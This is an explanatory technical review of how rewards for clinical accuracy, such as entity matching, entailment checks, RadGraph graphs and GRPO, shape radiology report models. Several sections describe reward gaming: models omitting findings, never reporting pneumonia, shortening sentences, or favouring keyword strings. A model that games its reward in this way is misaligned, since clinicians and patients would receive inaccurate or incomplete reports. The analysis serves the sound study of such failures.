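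Less exposure bias may also have helped. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on BLEU, another word-overlap score, computed on the models' own samples. For texts unlike the training data, the share of translations that were fluent but unrelated to the source fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. For texts similar to the training data, the share started at only 1–2%. The radiology test reports came from the same hospitals as the training reports, so this was probably a smaller factor.

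Zhang and colleagues decided when to stop each training run using the average of ROUGE and factual F1 on the tuning set, so even the "ROUGE only" version benefited somewhat from the labeller. They seem to have applied the same rule to the baseline, so it is unlikely to explain the 7.3-point gap.

The effect has since appeared in much newer models. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write reports directly from X-rays and measured clinical correctness with CheXbert, a neural labeller for the same 14 observations. Rewarding GLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, raised the model's CheXbert F1 from 49.0 to 56.0. A composite reward that included CheXbert's own output reached only 57.0. Outside medicine, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that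 training general-purpose models on BLEU made their answers more factually grounded than training them by imitation or with a learned reward model.

All of this depends on good references. When Chang and colleagues used BLEU to predict which of two answers people would prefer, it was right more than 72% of the time with references from strong models. With references from a very small model, it was right only 60.9% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer (65.1%). Radiologists write impressions from the same findings that the model receives, and much of each impression consists of findings, so overlap with these references indicates factual accuracy better than overlap with a news summary does.

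### What two radiologists preferred

Factual F1 relies on the labeller that supplied the reward, so the gains needed an independent check. For each of 50 Stanford patients, two radiologists ranked three impressions: the human reference, the baseline's output and the output of the model trained with both rewards. They didn't know which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the reward-trained model's output.

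| Compared with | Criterion | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fluency | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Baseline | Correctness and completeness | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Baseline | Overall quality | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Human reference | Fluency | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Human reference | Correctness and completeness | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Human reference | Overall quality | 44% | 17% | 39% |

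The loss of fluency is the clearest result. If the radiologists had no preference and all 100 judgements were independent, a split at least as uneven as the 33 to 7 on fluency would occur less than 0.01% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 31 to 14 on correctness about 2% of the time. Both radiologists judged summaries for the same 50 patients, so the true probabilities are higher.

The correctness rating also covered completeness, so it doesn't measure how many false statements the reward removed. The baseline design had left out critical information three times as often as it made inaccurate or unsupported statements. Because the reward penalises omissions, most of these preferences could be due to more complete summaries.

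Radiologists may also disagree about what counts as correct. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the vendor Rad AI and a cancer centre, collected ratings of impressions for 200 CT reports. Independent radiologists showed no preference between the human impressions and those of a model fine-tuned on the centre's own reports. But their agreement on correctness was only 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most ratings were close to the maximum, which lowers this statistic even when raters seldom differ, so the figure probably overstates the disagreement. With only two raters and 50 patients, the study is also weak evidence about correctness.

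The fluency problems are easy to find in the outputs. One impression from the reward-trained model ends "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration" (atelectasis is a partly collapsed lung). The repetition doesn't change any marks and barely lowers ROUGE-L, so only the likelihood term, which has a weight of 0.03, discourages it much. The baseline also had an advantage in fluency, because a stock phrase is always grammatical, while a model that lists several findings has more chances to write something clumsy.

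### Why low perplexity can mean generic text

To study style on a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate language model on about 222,000 human-written impressions and used it to compute the perplexity of each system's test outputs. They also included LexRank and BanditSum, two programs that copy selected sentences unchanged from the findings.

| Impressions | Stanford perplexity | Rhode Island perplexity |
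|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Baseline | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both rewards | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| LexRank | 10.8 | 36.9 |
| BanditSum | 9.9 | 40.9 |

Low perplexity is not a reliable sign of good writing here, since the baseline's summaries have lower perplexity than text written by radiologists. The copied sentences have the worst scores by far, even though radiologists wrote them. They are wordier than a typical impression, and the language model was trained only on impressions.

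The language model is not given the findings, so perplexity measures how common a text is among impressions in general. Suppose the model gives the four words "no significant interval change" a combined probability of 0.17. Their perplexity is $0.17^{-1/4} \approx 1.6$, whether the patient is stable or has a new pneumonia. Four words that report a specific finding might have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 and a perplexity of 10. A system can therefore lower the perplexity of its summaries by replacing findings with stock phrases. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality (2022)* showed that adding meaningless repeats to a text also lowered its perplexity.

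Zhang and colleagues took the reward-trained model's near-human perplexity as a sign of a more human style. The drop in stock phrases supports this, but clumsy wording also raises perplexity, and the radiologists still preferred the human impressions for fluency by 29 to 17.

Stock phrases remain a problem. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) examined systems that write reports from chest CT scans. One of them, CT-CHAT, gave exactly the same normal report for 28.9% of 1,564 cases, regardless of what the scan showed. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn that impressions drafted by large language models can become generic.

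The correctness reward discourages the stock phrase "no significant interval change" when the reference lists findings. In one Stanford example, the radiologist reported increased fluid in the lungs, effusions, and opacities that might be infection or atelectasis, but the baseline wrote only the stock phrase. The two texts agree on three of the nine labels, so the baseline scored 0.33.

If a patient's effusion is the same as last time, a radiologist may write only the stock "no change" phrase. The labeller will mark "no finding" as present, even though the patient still has an effusion. An output that correctly reports the effusion differs from this reference on two marks and scores 0.78, while the stock phrase alone scores 1. The reward favours the less informative summary in such cases, which may be one reason the trained model still used the phrase more often than radiologists did.

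## Chest X-ray reports rewarded for entities that match and are not contradicted

A reward based on a fixed list of conditions can't detect errors about anything not on the list, and it requires handwritten extraction rules. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with an entity recogniser for body parts and observations, and adds an entailment model to catch contradictions. Its loss combines entity overlap, entailment and likelihood.

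The task is also harder than summarising a radiologist's findings, because the model has to write the findings section itself from one or more X-ray images of a patient. The images are the source, and the radiologist's findings section is the reference.

### Two ways to count a match

The first reward is the exact-match reward, or factENT. Let $E_{\text{gen}}$ be the entities in the output and $E_{\text{ref}}$ those in the reference. Precision and recall are

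$$\text{pr} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{gen}}|}\sum_{e \in E_{\text{gen}}} \delta(e, E_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{rc} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{e \in E_{\text{ref}}} \delta(e, E_{\text{gen}}),$$

where $\delta(e, E)$ is 1 if the entity $e$ occurs in $E$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is their F1.

Suppose the reference is "No left pleural effusion. Mild edema." and the output is "Left pleural effusion. Mild edema." (Edema is fluid in the lung tissue.) If the entities are "pleural", "effusion" and "edema", all three appear in both texts. Precision, recall and the reward are therefore all 1, although the output reports an effusion that the radiologist ruled out.

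The second reward, the entailing-match reward or factENTNLI, uses the same formulas with a stricter test in place of $\delta$. For an entity $e$, let $h$ be the sentence that contains it, and let $p$ be the sentence in the other text that is most similar to $h$ according to BERTScore. The entailment model takes $p$ as the premise and $h$ as the hypothesis, and the entity's credit is

$$\phi(e, E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \in E \text{ and } \text{NLI}(p, h) \neq \text{contradiction} \\ 1 & \text{if } \text{NLI}(p, h) = \text{entailment} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

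In the example, "Left pleural effusion" contradicts "No left pleural effusion", so "pleural" and "effusion" no longer count as matches. "Edema" still counts, so precision is 1/3. Recall is also 1/3, because the contradiction holds in both directions. The reward drops from 1 to 1/3, provided the entailment model's predictions are correct.

The second line of the formula gives credit to an entity that has no exact match in the other text if that text entails the entity's sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the output reports a small right pleural effusion and the reference reports small bilateral effusions. "Effusion" and "effusions" are different strings, but effusions on both sides imply one on the right, so "effusion" counts towards precision. Recall requires entailment in the other direction, and an effusion on the right does not imply effusions on both sides, so "effusions" in the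 reference gets no credit.

An exact match also earns full credit when the entailment model's output is neutral, so how much the reward fails to penalize depends on what that model has learned to classify as neutral.

### Teaching an entailment model radiology

Miura and colleagues first tried a classifier trained on MedNLI, a set of about 13,000 clinical sentence pairs. It reached 80.9% accuracy on MedNLI's test set but only 53.3% on pairs from radiology reports. No labelled radiology pairs existed for training, so they wrote six rules to automatically select and label sentence pairs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital.

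| Label | Condition | Example (premise / hypothesis, shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Similar sentences; the premise contains all the hypothesis's entities | Heart mildly enlarged / heart mild-to-moderately enlarged |
| Neutral | Similar sentences; the hypothesis has an extra entity | No edema or consolidation / no consolidation, effusion or edema |
| Neutral | Same entities; opposite modifiers | Small left effusion / small right effusion |
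| Neutral | Same types of entity; no entity in common | Atelectasis in both lower lobes / enlarged heart outline |
| Neutral | Same entities; different status words | Heart outline normal / heart outline unchanged |
| Contradiction | Overlapping entities; one sentence is a negation | Small effusions on both sides / no effusions |

The rules produced 2,000 entailment pairs, 2,000 contradiction pairs, and 500 of each type of neutral pair. Adding these 6,000 pairs to the training data raised accuracy on radiology pairs from 53.3% to 77.8%. Accuracy on MedNLI fell slightly, to 79.8%.

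A medical expert and a computer scientist labelled the radiology test pairs, which Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released as the public dataset *RadNLI*. The MedNLI classifier would probably score higher than 53.3% on ordinary pairs. Most randomly chosen pairs are neutral, so the researchers used a MedNLI-trained model to pick equal numbers of pairs that it classified as entailed, neutral and contradictory. This selection favours pairs that such a model wrongly classifies as entailed or contradictory. Even so, 24.5 points is a large improvement from 6,000 pairs that nobody labelled by hand.

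The new classifier still gets more than one pair in five wrong. Larger models have since done better on the same test. *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (Liu, Hyland and colleagues, 2023) reported an average F1 of 89.3 over the three labels for GPT-4, compared with 79.8 for the best earlier radiology model, though GPT-4 reached only 78.9 on pairs that require radiology knowledge. Small classifiers are still used. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) used one to label the sentences of generated reports, after it reached 80.0% accuracy on the RadNLI test, compared with 77.5% for GPT-4o with a brief prompt.

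The reward misses some errors because of the rules themselves. If the output puts a small effusion on the left and the reference puts it on the right, the third rule trains the classifier to label the pair neutral. The entities "pleural" and "effusion" match exactly, so both earn full credit, and the output loses no reward for naming the wrong side. The entailment rule also ignores severity, as its example shows, so a model can change "mild" to "moderate" without losing any reward.

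### One loss with three terms

The training loss has the same form as the one that Zhang and colleagues used for radiology summaries:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{NLG}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{FACT}}.$$

$L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the likelihood loss, and the other two terms are self-critical losses. $L_{\text{NLG}}$ uses BERTScore as its reward, and $L_{\text{FACT}}$ uses one of the two entity rewards. Miura and colleagues set the weights to $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, $\lambda_2 = 0.495$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.495$. They first trained the model on the likelihood loss alone, then continued training with the full loss.

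With equal weights, a gain in entity F1 cancels an equally large loss in BERTScore. Suppose a sampled report scores 0.10 higher than the greedy report on entity F1 and 0.02 lower on BERTScore. If both reward terms use the same sample, together they raise the log-probability of each sampled word with a weight of 0.495 × (0.10 − 0.02) ≈ 0.04. The likelihood term raises the log-probability of each reference word with a weight of 0.01. Its influence per word is therefore about a quarter of theirs in this case, although it has only 1% of the total loss weight.

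The entity rewards need to be combined with these other terms because neither reward measures grammar. A bare list of the right findings would have perfect exact-match precision. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes the same weakness in a related entity-based reward, which can score an incoherent string of medical keywords higher than a more useful and readable report.

For comparison, Miura and colleagues trained a model with BERTScore as the only reward, at a weight of 0.99, and the same likelihood weight of 0.01. Adding an entity reward therefore halved the weight on BERTScore, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. They tried likelihood weights of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001 but did not publish the results. When they combined the two rewards, they always weighted them equally, so their experiments don't show how the balance between BERTScore and the entity reward affects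 the reports.

### Where the gains came from

The models were trained on 152,173 MIMIC-CXR reports. They were tested on 2,347 other MIMIC-CXR reports and 3,335 reports from Open-i, a collection from Indiana hospitals that was not used in training.

To measure clinical correctness, Miura and colleagues ran the CheXbert labeller on each output and reference and pooled the results for five observations: atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), edema and pleural effusion. This clinical F1 is a more independent test than the one Zhang and colleagues had, because CheXbert was not used to compute any of the rewards.

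Every model in the table also trained on the likelihood loss.

| Test set | Reward | CIDEr | factENT | factENTNLI | Clinical precision | Clinical recall | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore | 58 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore + exact match | 49 | 39.5 | 34.8 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore + entailing match | 51 | 38.5 | 37.9 | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
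| Open-i | BERTScore | 87 | 41.5 | 44.1 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 47.2 |
| Open-i | BERTScore + exact match | 100 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 48.3 |
| Open-i | BERTScore + entailing match | 103 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 22.1 points in clinical F1 on MIMIC-CXR, from 34.6 to 56.7. The 34.6 is the score of R2Gen, an earlier system with a different architecture that reads only one image at a time. Miura and colleagues' own network already reached 44.7 when trained on the likelihood loss alone. Of the 22.1 points, 10.1 therefore come from the change of system, 10.2 from the BERTScore reward and 1.8 from either entity reward.

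BERTScore does not check facts, so this repeats the pattern in radiology summaries, where most of the improvement came with the ROUGE reward. The last 1.8 points are also uncertain, because Miura and colleagues trained three models for each setting and reported the one that did best on the tuning data, without saying how much the three differed.

Experiments in an earlier version of the paper suggest that the value of an entity reward depends on which other reward it is combined with. Adding exact match to CIDEr raised clinical F1 from 50.7 to 59.7, while adding it to BERTScore raised F1 only from 62.0 to 64.0. (These scores are higher than those in the later version because the earlier version counted more findings as positive.) The model seems to learn much the same thing from BERTScore and exact match, so adding exact match to BERTScore helps little.

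Exact match lowered CIDEr on MIMIC-CXR by about nine points. This doesn't show a loss of fluency, because CIDEr measures resemblance to the reference, and the same reward raised it by about twelve points on Open-i. Nobody rated the fluency of the entity-rewarded reports. When CIDEr was also a reward, adding exact match lowered it by less than one point on MIMIC-CXR, so the nine-point drop probably reflects a change in wording that the loss did not strongly discourage.

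### More findings or fewer false alarms

Both entity rewards reached a clinical F1 of 56.7 on MIMIC-CXR, one with higher precision and the other with higher recall. The references mark the five observations as present 2,713 times in all, and the published precision and recall imply the approximate counts below.

| Reward | Correctly reported | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 1,830 | 2,120 | 880 |
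| BERTScore + exact match | 1,990 | 2,300 | 730 |
| BERTScore + entailing match | 1,770 | 1,750 | 950 |

With the exact-match reward, the model found about 160 more of the conditions in the references but also raised about 180 more false alarms, which is worse if the aim is to reduce false statements. With the entailing-match reward, it raised about 370 fewer false alarms, a 17% reduction, but missed about 70 more conditions.

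That figure is net, since false alarms rose by about 180 for atelectasis, 130 for cardiomegaly and 100 for edema but fell by about 210 for consolidation. The references report atelectasis in 26% of cases, the BERTScore model in 43%, and the exact-match model in 55%. F1 encourages this over-reporting because, as with words in ROUGE, adding an entity raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.395, that threshold is about 20%, which is below the 26% of references that report atelectasis, so even a model with no information about the image would raise its expected score by mentioning atelectasis every time.

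Exact match also gives the same credit for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". With the entailment check, a sentence that affirms a condition and contradicts the reference loses the credit for every entity it contains, so denying a condition that radiologists usually rule out is safer than affirming it. On MIMIC-CXR, the entailing-match model found none of the 424 cases of pneumonia, while the other two models found 16% and 17% of them. Its accuracy on pneumonia, 81.9%, is exactly what a model would get by never reporting the disease. On Open-i it also found none of the 109 cases. Its recall for atelectasis remained high, at 76.2%, perhaps because radiologists seldom mention atelectasis just to rule it out.

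Miura and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the model gaming the reward with short sentences. A short claim follows more easily from a detailed reference sentence, and their entailing-match model wrote 7.84 words per sentence, compared with 8.52 for the exact-match model. Shortening also lowers recall in the reward only slightly. If the reference reports "small left pleural effusion", an output of "pleural effusion" still matches both entities without giving the size or side. This may explain vaguer reports, but the complete absence of pneumonia fits better with the advantage of denying findings.

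The clinical F1 in the main results covers five observations, which include neither pneumonia nor lung opacity, a cloudy area on the X-ray. The references report lung opacity 798 times, more often than any of the five. Recall for it fell from 41.6% with BERTScore to 10.4% with exact match and 26.6% with the entailing match. A simple average of F1 over all 14 CheXbert labels falls from 33.4 with BERTScore to 31.0 with exact match and 30.6 with the entailing match, but rare conditions make that average unstable. Pooling the counts for every condition instead gives roughly 48, 49 and 47, in the same order, so the three models are nearly equal. The advantage of the entity rewards is specific to the five observations chosen.

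An independent test produced a different ranking. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, ran the released models on 1,624 MIMIC-CXR studies and averaged F1 over the 14 labels. The entailing-match model scored 0.311, the exact-match model 0.235 and R2Gen 0.160. CvT2DistilGPT2, a later system, was trained without a reward and was given only one image at a time, but still scored higher than the exact-match model, at 0.258.

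The test sets differ, which may explain some of the disagreement with the published tables. The released models may also differ from the ones used to produce those tables. Nicolson and colleagues found that the entailing-match model never detected an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest), but the original paper reports a recall of 47.7% for it. Neither comparison establishes which of the two entity rewards is better overall.

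### A reward that never consults the image

Like the earlier reference-based rewards, both entity rewards penalise correct findings that the radiologist left out, so some of the false alarms counted above may be correct descriptions of the image. The reward can also favour statements that no image could support, which is a more serious error for factual consistency.

Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one. This model receives only the current images, but it learned to write comparisons anyway. In two example reports from Miura and colleagues, the entailing-match model wrote that "the lung volumes are lower compared to the prior chest radiograph". The reference report for the first describes the low lung volumes as constant. Nicolson and colleagues print an output with the same sentence for a patient who had no earlier study available. In another of their examples,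 the phrase is merged into a sentence about a feeding tube that "ends in the stomach are lower compared to the prior chest radiograph".

An entailment model may not catch such inventions. In one *RadNLI* pair, the premise is "No pleural effusions or pneumothorax" and the hypothesis is "Previously seen pneumothorax is no longer visualized". The experts labelled the pair as entailment, although the premise doesn't establish that anyone had seen a pneumothorax before. A classifier that assigned the same label would give full credit to an output that invented the earlier pneumothorax.

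Even an example that the paper presents as an improvement has this problem. The exact-match model reported minimal atelectasis, which the reference does not mention, and the entailing-match model left it out. But the entailing-match model's report mentions surgical clips and wires from a past chest operation, which the reference does not mention either. The image might show them, but comparing the two texts cannot establish that.

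The human evaluation doesn't resolve the question, because it tested the model rewarded for BERTScore and neither of the models with an entity reward. The remaining evidence comes from automatic scores. Miura and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each score and clinical accuracy, according to CheXbert, across the BERTScore model's reports. The correlation was 0.310 for the entailing match, 0.248 for exact match, 0.186 for BERTScore and 0.051 for CIDEr. With the entailment check, the reward correlates better with clinical accuracy than exact match does, but the correlation is still weak.

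CheXbert may not be the right standard either. *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes a comparison in which F1 from the older CheXpert labels did not agree well with radiologists' judgements of factual correctness, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 agreed better. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes RadGraph F1 as the individual metric that best matches radiologists' assessments. RadGraph F1 compares the entities in two reports and the relations between them, such as which body part a finding belongs to. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of comparison into a training reward.

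## Chest X-ray reports rewarded for matching entities and relations

A reward for matching entities can be high even when the relations between them are wrong. If the reference is "left effusion, right opacity" and the generated report is "right effusion, left opacity", the exact-match reward is 1 because both contain the same four entities, even though both findings are on the wrong side. Delbrouck and colleagues turned each report into a graph, which also records where a finding is and which words describe it.

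### From a report to a graph

The graphs follow RadGraph, a dataset of 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. A language model fine-tuned on these reports can annotate other reports in the same way. Each entity becomes a node with one of four labels: anatomy, observation present, observation absent or observation uncertain. Observations include diseases and descriptive words such as "small" or "increased". Arrows between nodes represent relations. "Small" *modifies* "effusion", an effusion is *located at* a part of the body, and an opacity can be *suggestive of* an infection.

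Delbrouck and colleagues defined three rewards on these graphs, which later papers call simple, partial and complete. Each reward converts a graph into a set of entries:

- The simple reward makes one entry per entity, with its text and its label.
- The partial reward adds a 1 to that entry if an arrow starts at the entity, and a 0 if none does.
- The complete reward makes one entry per arrow, with the entity, its label, the type of relation and the entity at the other end. Entities where no arrow starts get an entry with only their text and label.

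The reward is the F1 between the output's entries and the reference's entries.

Suppose the reference is "Small left effusion. Basal atelectasis." and the output is "Small right effusion. Atelectasis." Suppose the annotating model draws an arrow from "small" to "effusion", and from each disease to its location if stated.

| Entity | In the reference | In the output | Simple | Partial | Complete |
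|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | modifies effusion | modifies effusion | match | match | match |
| effusion | located at left | located at right | match | match | – |
| atelectasis | located at basal | no relation | match | – | – |
| left | anatomy | missing | – | – | – |
| basal | anatomy | missing | – | – | – |
| right | missing | anatomy | – | – | – |

The reference has five entries and the output has four, so with $m$ matches the reward is $2m/9$. This gives 0.67 for the simple reward, 0.44 for the partial one and 0.22 for the complete one. The partial reward only checks whether the report gives some relation for an entity, so "effusion" counts as a match despite the wrong side. For the same reason, the report with the effusion and the opacity swapped still gets the full partial reward. Only the complete reward is lower for that report, at 0.5.

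### What the labels do in place of an entailment model

RadGraph's labels can detect some of the contradictions for which Miura and colleagues needed an entailment model, because an effusion labelled present doesn't match one labelled absent. If the reference is "No left pleural effusion. Mild edema." and the output leaves out the "No", four of the five entities still match, and the simple reward is 0.80. This penalises the contradiction less than the entailing-match reward, which was 1/3, because "left" and "pleural" still match. But with the labels, there is no need to pair up sentences or rely on an error-prone classifier.

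The graph also covers some errors that the entailing-match reward misses. Sides and sizes are entities, so a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side loses some credit. A report that calls a possible pneumonia definite also loses some credit, because "uncertain" is a separate label.

An entailment model can still do things that labels can't, such as recognise that "the heart is enlarged" follows from "cardiomegaly". RadGraph entries match only if the words match. And since the entries form a set, a report can contain both "effusion, present" and "effusion, absent". Adding an entry usually raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, which is about 17% at an F1 of 0.35. So if the reference has a 50% chance of reporting an effusion and a 30% chance of denying one, a report that does both has a higher expected score than a report that does only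 one. Delbrouck and colleagues print an output that describes a small right pleural effusion, then denies any pleural effusion in the next sentence.

### Results with a small model in 2022

Delbrouck and colleagues trained a small network, with 25.8 million parameters, first on the likelihood loss and then on a reward. Their formula for the second stage contains only the reward, but their limitations section gives weights of 0.495 for the RadGraph reward, 0.495 for BERTScore and 0.01 for the likelihood loss, the same weights Miura and colleagues used. They kept BERTScore and the likelihood loss because they expected the RadGraph reward alone to encourage ungrammatical strings of medical words, such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural".

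The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR, plus clinical F1 on Open-i. Clinical F1 again covers the five observations that Miura and colleagues used.

| Training | Clinical F1 | Clinical F1, Open-i | ROUGE-L | Simple score | Partial score | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.8 | 33.1 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Simple reward | 59.4 | 46.8 | 26.3 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
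| Partial reward | 62.2 | 49.1 | 26.5 | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| Complete reward | 51.4 | 45.3 | 25.9 | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 |

On MIMIC-CXR, clinical F1 was 17.4 points higher with the partial reward than with likelihood training, and 5.5 points higher than with either of Miura and colleagues' entity rewards. On Open-i, the lead over their exact-match model was only 0.8 points. The improvement on MIMIC-CXR seems to extend beyond the five chosen observations. Over all 14, the partial reward reached 56.0, while Miura and colleagues' models score roughly 48 if both figures pool the counts the same way.

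It is unclear how much of the gain came from RadGraph, because Delbrouck and colleagues didn't train a model on BERTScore alone. If BERTScore added about 10 points, as it did for Miura and colleagues, the partial reward added around 7, which is still much more than their entity rewards added.

Delbrouck and colleagues also published precision and recall for each label, from which we can estimate how many statements matched. The table gives rough numbers per 100 observations of each kind in the reference reports.

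| Observation | Training | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Likelihood only | 16 | 43 |
| Present | Partial reward | 30 | 59 |
| Absent | Likelihood only | 48 | 114 |
| Absent | Partial reward | 47 | 48 |

Reports from the likelihood-trained model denied far more findings than radiologists' reports did. Reward training removed more than half of the unmatched denials with almost no loss of matched ones. It also nearly doubled the number of matched positive findings, but increased unmatched ones by about a third. Precision rose for both positive and negative findings, but the number of unsupported positive findings probably grew.

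The "uncertain" label had the opposite effect to the one intended. The likelihood-trained model matched only 3.0% of the uncertain observations in the references, and the reward-trained model matched none. The threshold rule may explain this, because when the likelihood-trained model hedged, it matched the reference 13.5% of the time, below the 17% needed once the reward reaches 0.35. Leaving out the finding or stating it firmly then has a better expected score than hedging. About 30% of the words that the references marked as uncertain appeared in the output as definitely present or absent.

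Two radiologists compared reports from the partial-reward model and Miura and colleagues' entailing-match model for up to 100 patients. With the X-ray in view, they judged each report's correctness, completeness and consistency. Both preferred the partial-reward model on average, though not in every case. This comparison is better evidence than the automatic scores, but it tests two complete systems, and the instructions didn't ask about fluency.

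### Why the strictest reward did worse

The complete reward checks the most but gave the smallest gain in clinical F1. It beat the partial reward only on its own score (by 0.3 points) and on BLEU-4, a measure of matching four-word sequences (by 0.2).

Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the complete reward is too restrictive. After training with it, only 20.4% of the model's relations matched the reference in every detail, so the rest received no reward even if they were partly right. Under the looser test of the partial reward, 38.7% of relations counted as correct.

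A low success rate alone shouldn't matter much, since self-critical training uses only differences between scores. The larger problem is probably that the complete reward treats errors of very different importance the same. If the output puts an effusion on the wrong side, its "effusion" entry gets no credit, the same as if the model had named the wrong disease. The model therefore gets little reward for naming the right disease unless it also gets the location right, while clinical F1 measures only whether it found the disease.

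The complete reward can also rise when a report omits a correct finding. In the example above, shortening "Small right effusion. Atelectasis." to "Small effusion." removes the correct diagnosis of atelectasis but raises the score from 0.22 to 2 × 1/(2 + 5) ≈ 0.29. The shorter report has two entries, of which only "small" matches under the complete reward. The simple reward falls from 0.67 to 0.57 and the partial reward from 0.44 to 0.29.

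This didn't lead to very short reports in 2022, at least with the partial reward. The median report was 25% shorter than the references after likelihood training and only 7% shorter after reward training.

### The same kind of reward with GRPO

By 2025, researchers were writing reports with general-purpose vision-language models that have billions of parameters, and most of them replaced self-critical training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each source, the model samples a group of outputs, and each output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

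$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training raises the probability of every word in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a probability, and a KL penalty ties the model to its likelihood-trained predecessor, the anchor model. The usual loss has no likelihood term.

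If four reports score 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39 give the same advantages, so a tiny difference in reward can have as much influence as a large one.

Gundersen and colleagues applied GRPO to RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model they had first fine-tuned on chest X-ray tasks. They sampled eight reports per image and used a KL penalty weight of 0.01. Four runs differed only in the reward. One used the complete RadGraph reward, and another used RadCliQ, a weighted combination of RadGraph F1, CheXbert label similarity, BERTScore and BLEU. The GREEN column gives the score from a language model that counts matched findings and clinically significant errors.

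| Reward | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 19.0 | 53.3 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph (complete) | 34.1 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 23.5 | 93 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 171 |

With the RadGraph reward, reports shrank to less than half their length, and every score fell except RadGraph F1, which rose by only 1.1 points. The word-overlap reward GLEU raised it by 6.3. The RadGraph column uses the partial score, so the model may have gained more on the complete score, which it was trained on. Gundersen and colleagues call the result reward hacking (another name for reward gaming). They don't print any of the short reports, but the drop in CheXbert F1 suggests that the model left out many findings, which fits the incentive in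 the "Small effusion." example.

The RadGraph score was harmless as one part of RadCliQ, and *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) later used RadCliQ as the reward for its own GRPO baseline. It generated and scored all the reports once, before training, to save computing time. Computing time also limits the choice of reward. According to *EditGRPO* (2025), GREEN agrees better with human raters than other clinical scores do, but it needs a language model for every evaluation and is much slower.

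### When a string of keywords beats a readable report

*REVA-PO* shows a different way to exploit a RadGraph reward. In its example, the reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. A readable report of the same facts scores 0.500, while a string that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" scores 0.750.

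The repeated words don't lower the keyword string's score because the reward compares sets, and word order matters only if it affects the labels and relations. The readable candidate also loses credit for paraphrasing the reference's "heart size" and "normal" as "cardiac silhouette is unremarkable", while the keyword string copies the original words. BLEU scores the readable candidate higher, at 0.167 versus 0.029 for the string, because it counts matching sequences of words.

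This example shows that the reward can favour gibberish, but the paper's RadGraph-trained model evidently didn't produce it. The model's BLEU-4 rose slightly with training, from 0.118 to 0.123, whereas keyword strings would have scored close to zero. Its CheXpert F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.480. Training on BLEU-4 instead raised BLEU-4 to 0.143 and CheXpert F1 to 0.506, so the word-overlap reward improved diagnostic accuracy more than the clinical-entity reward did.

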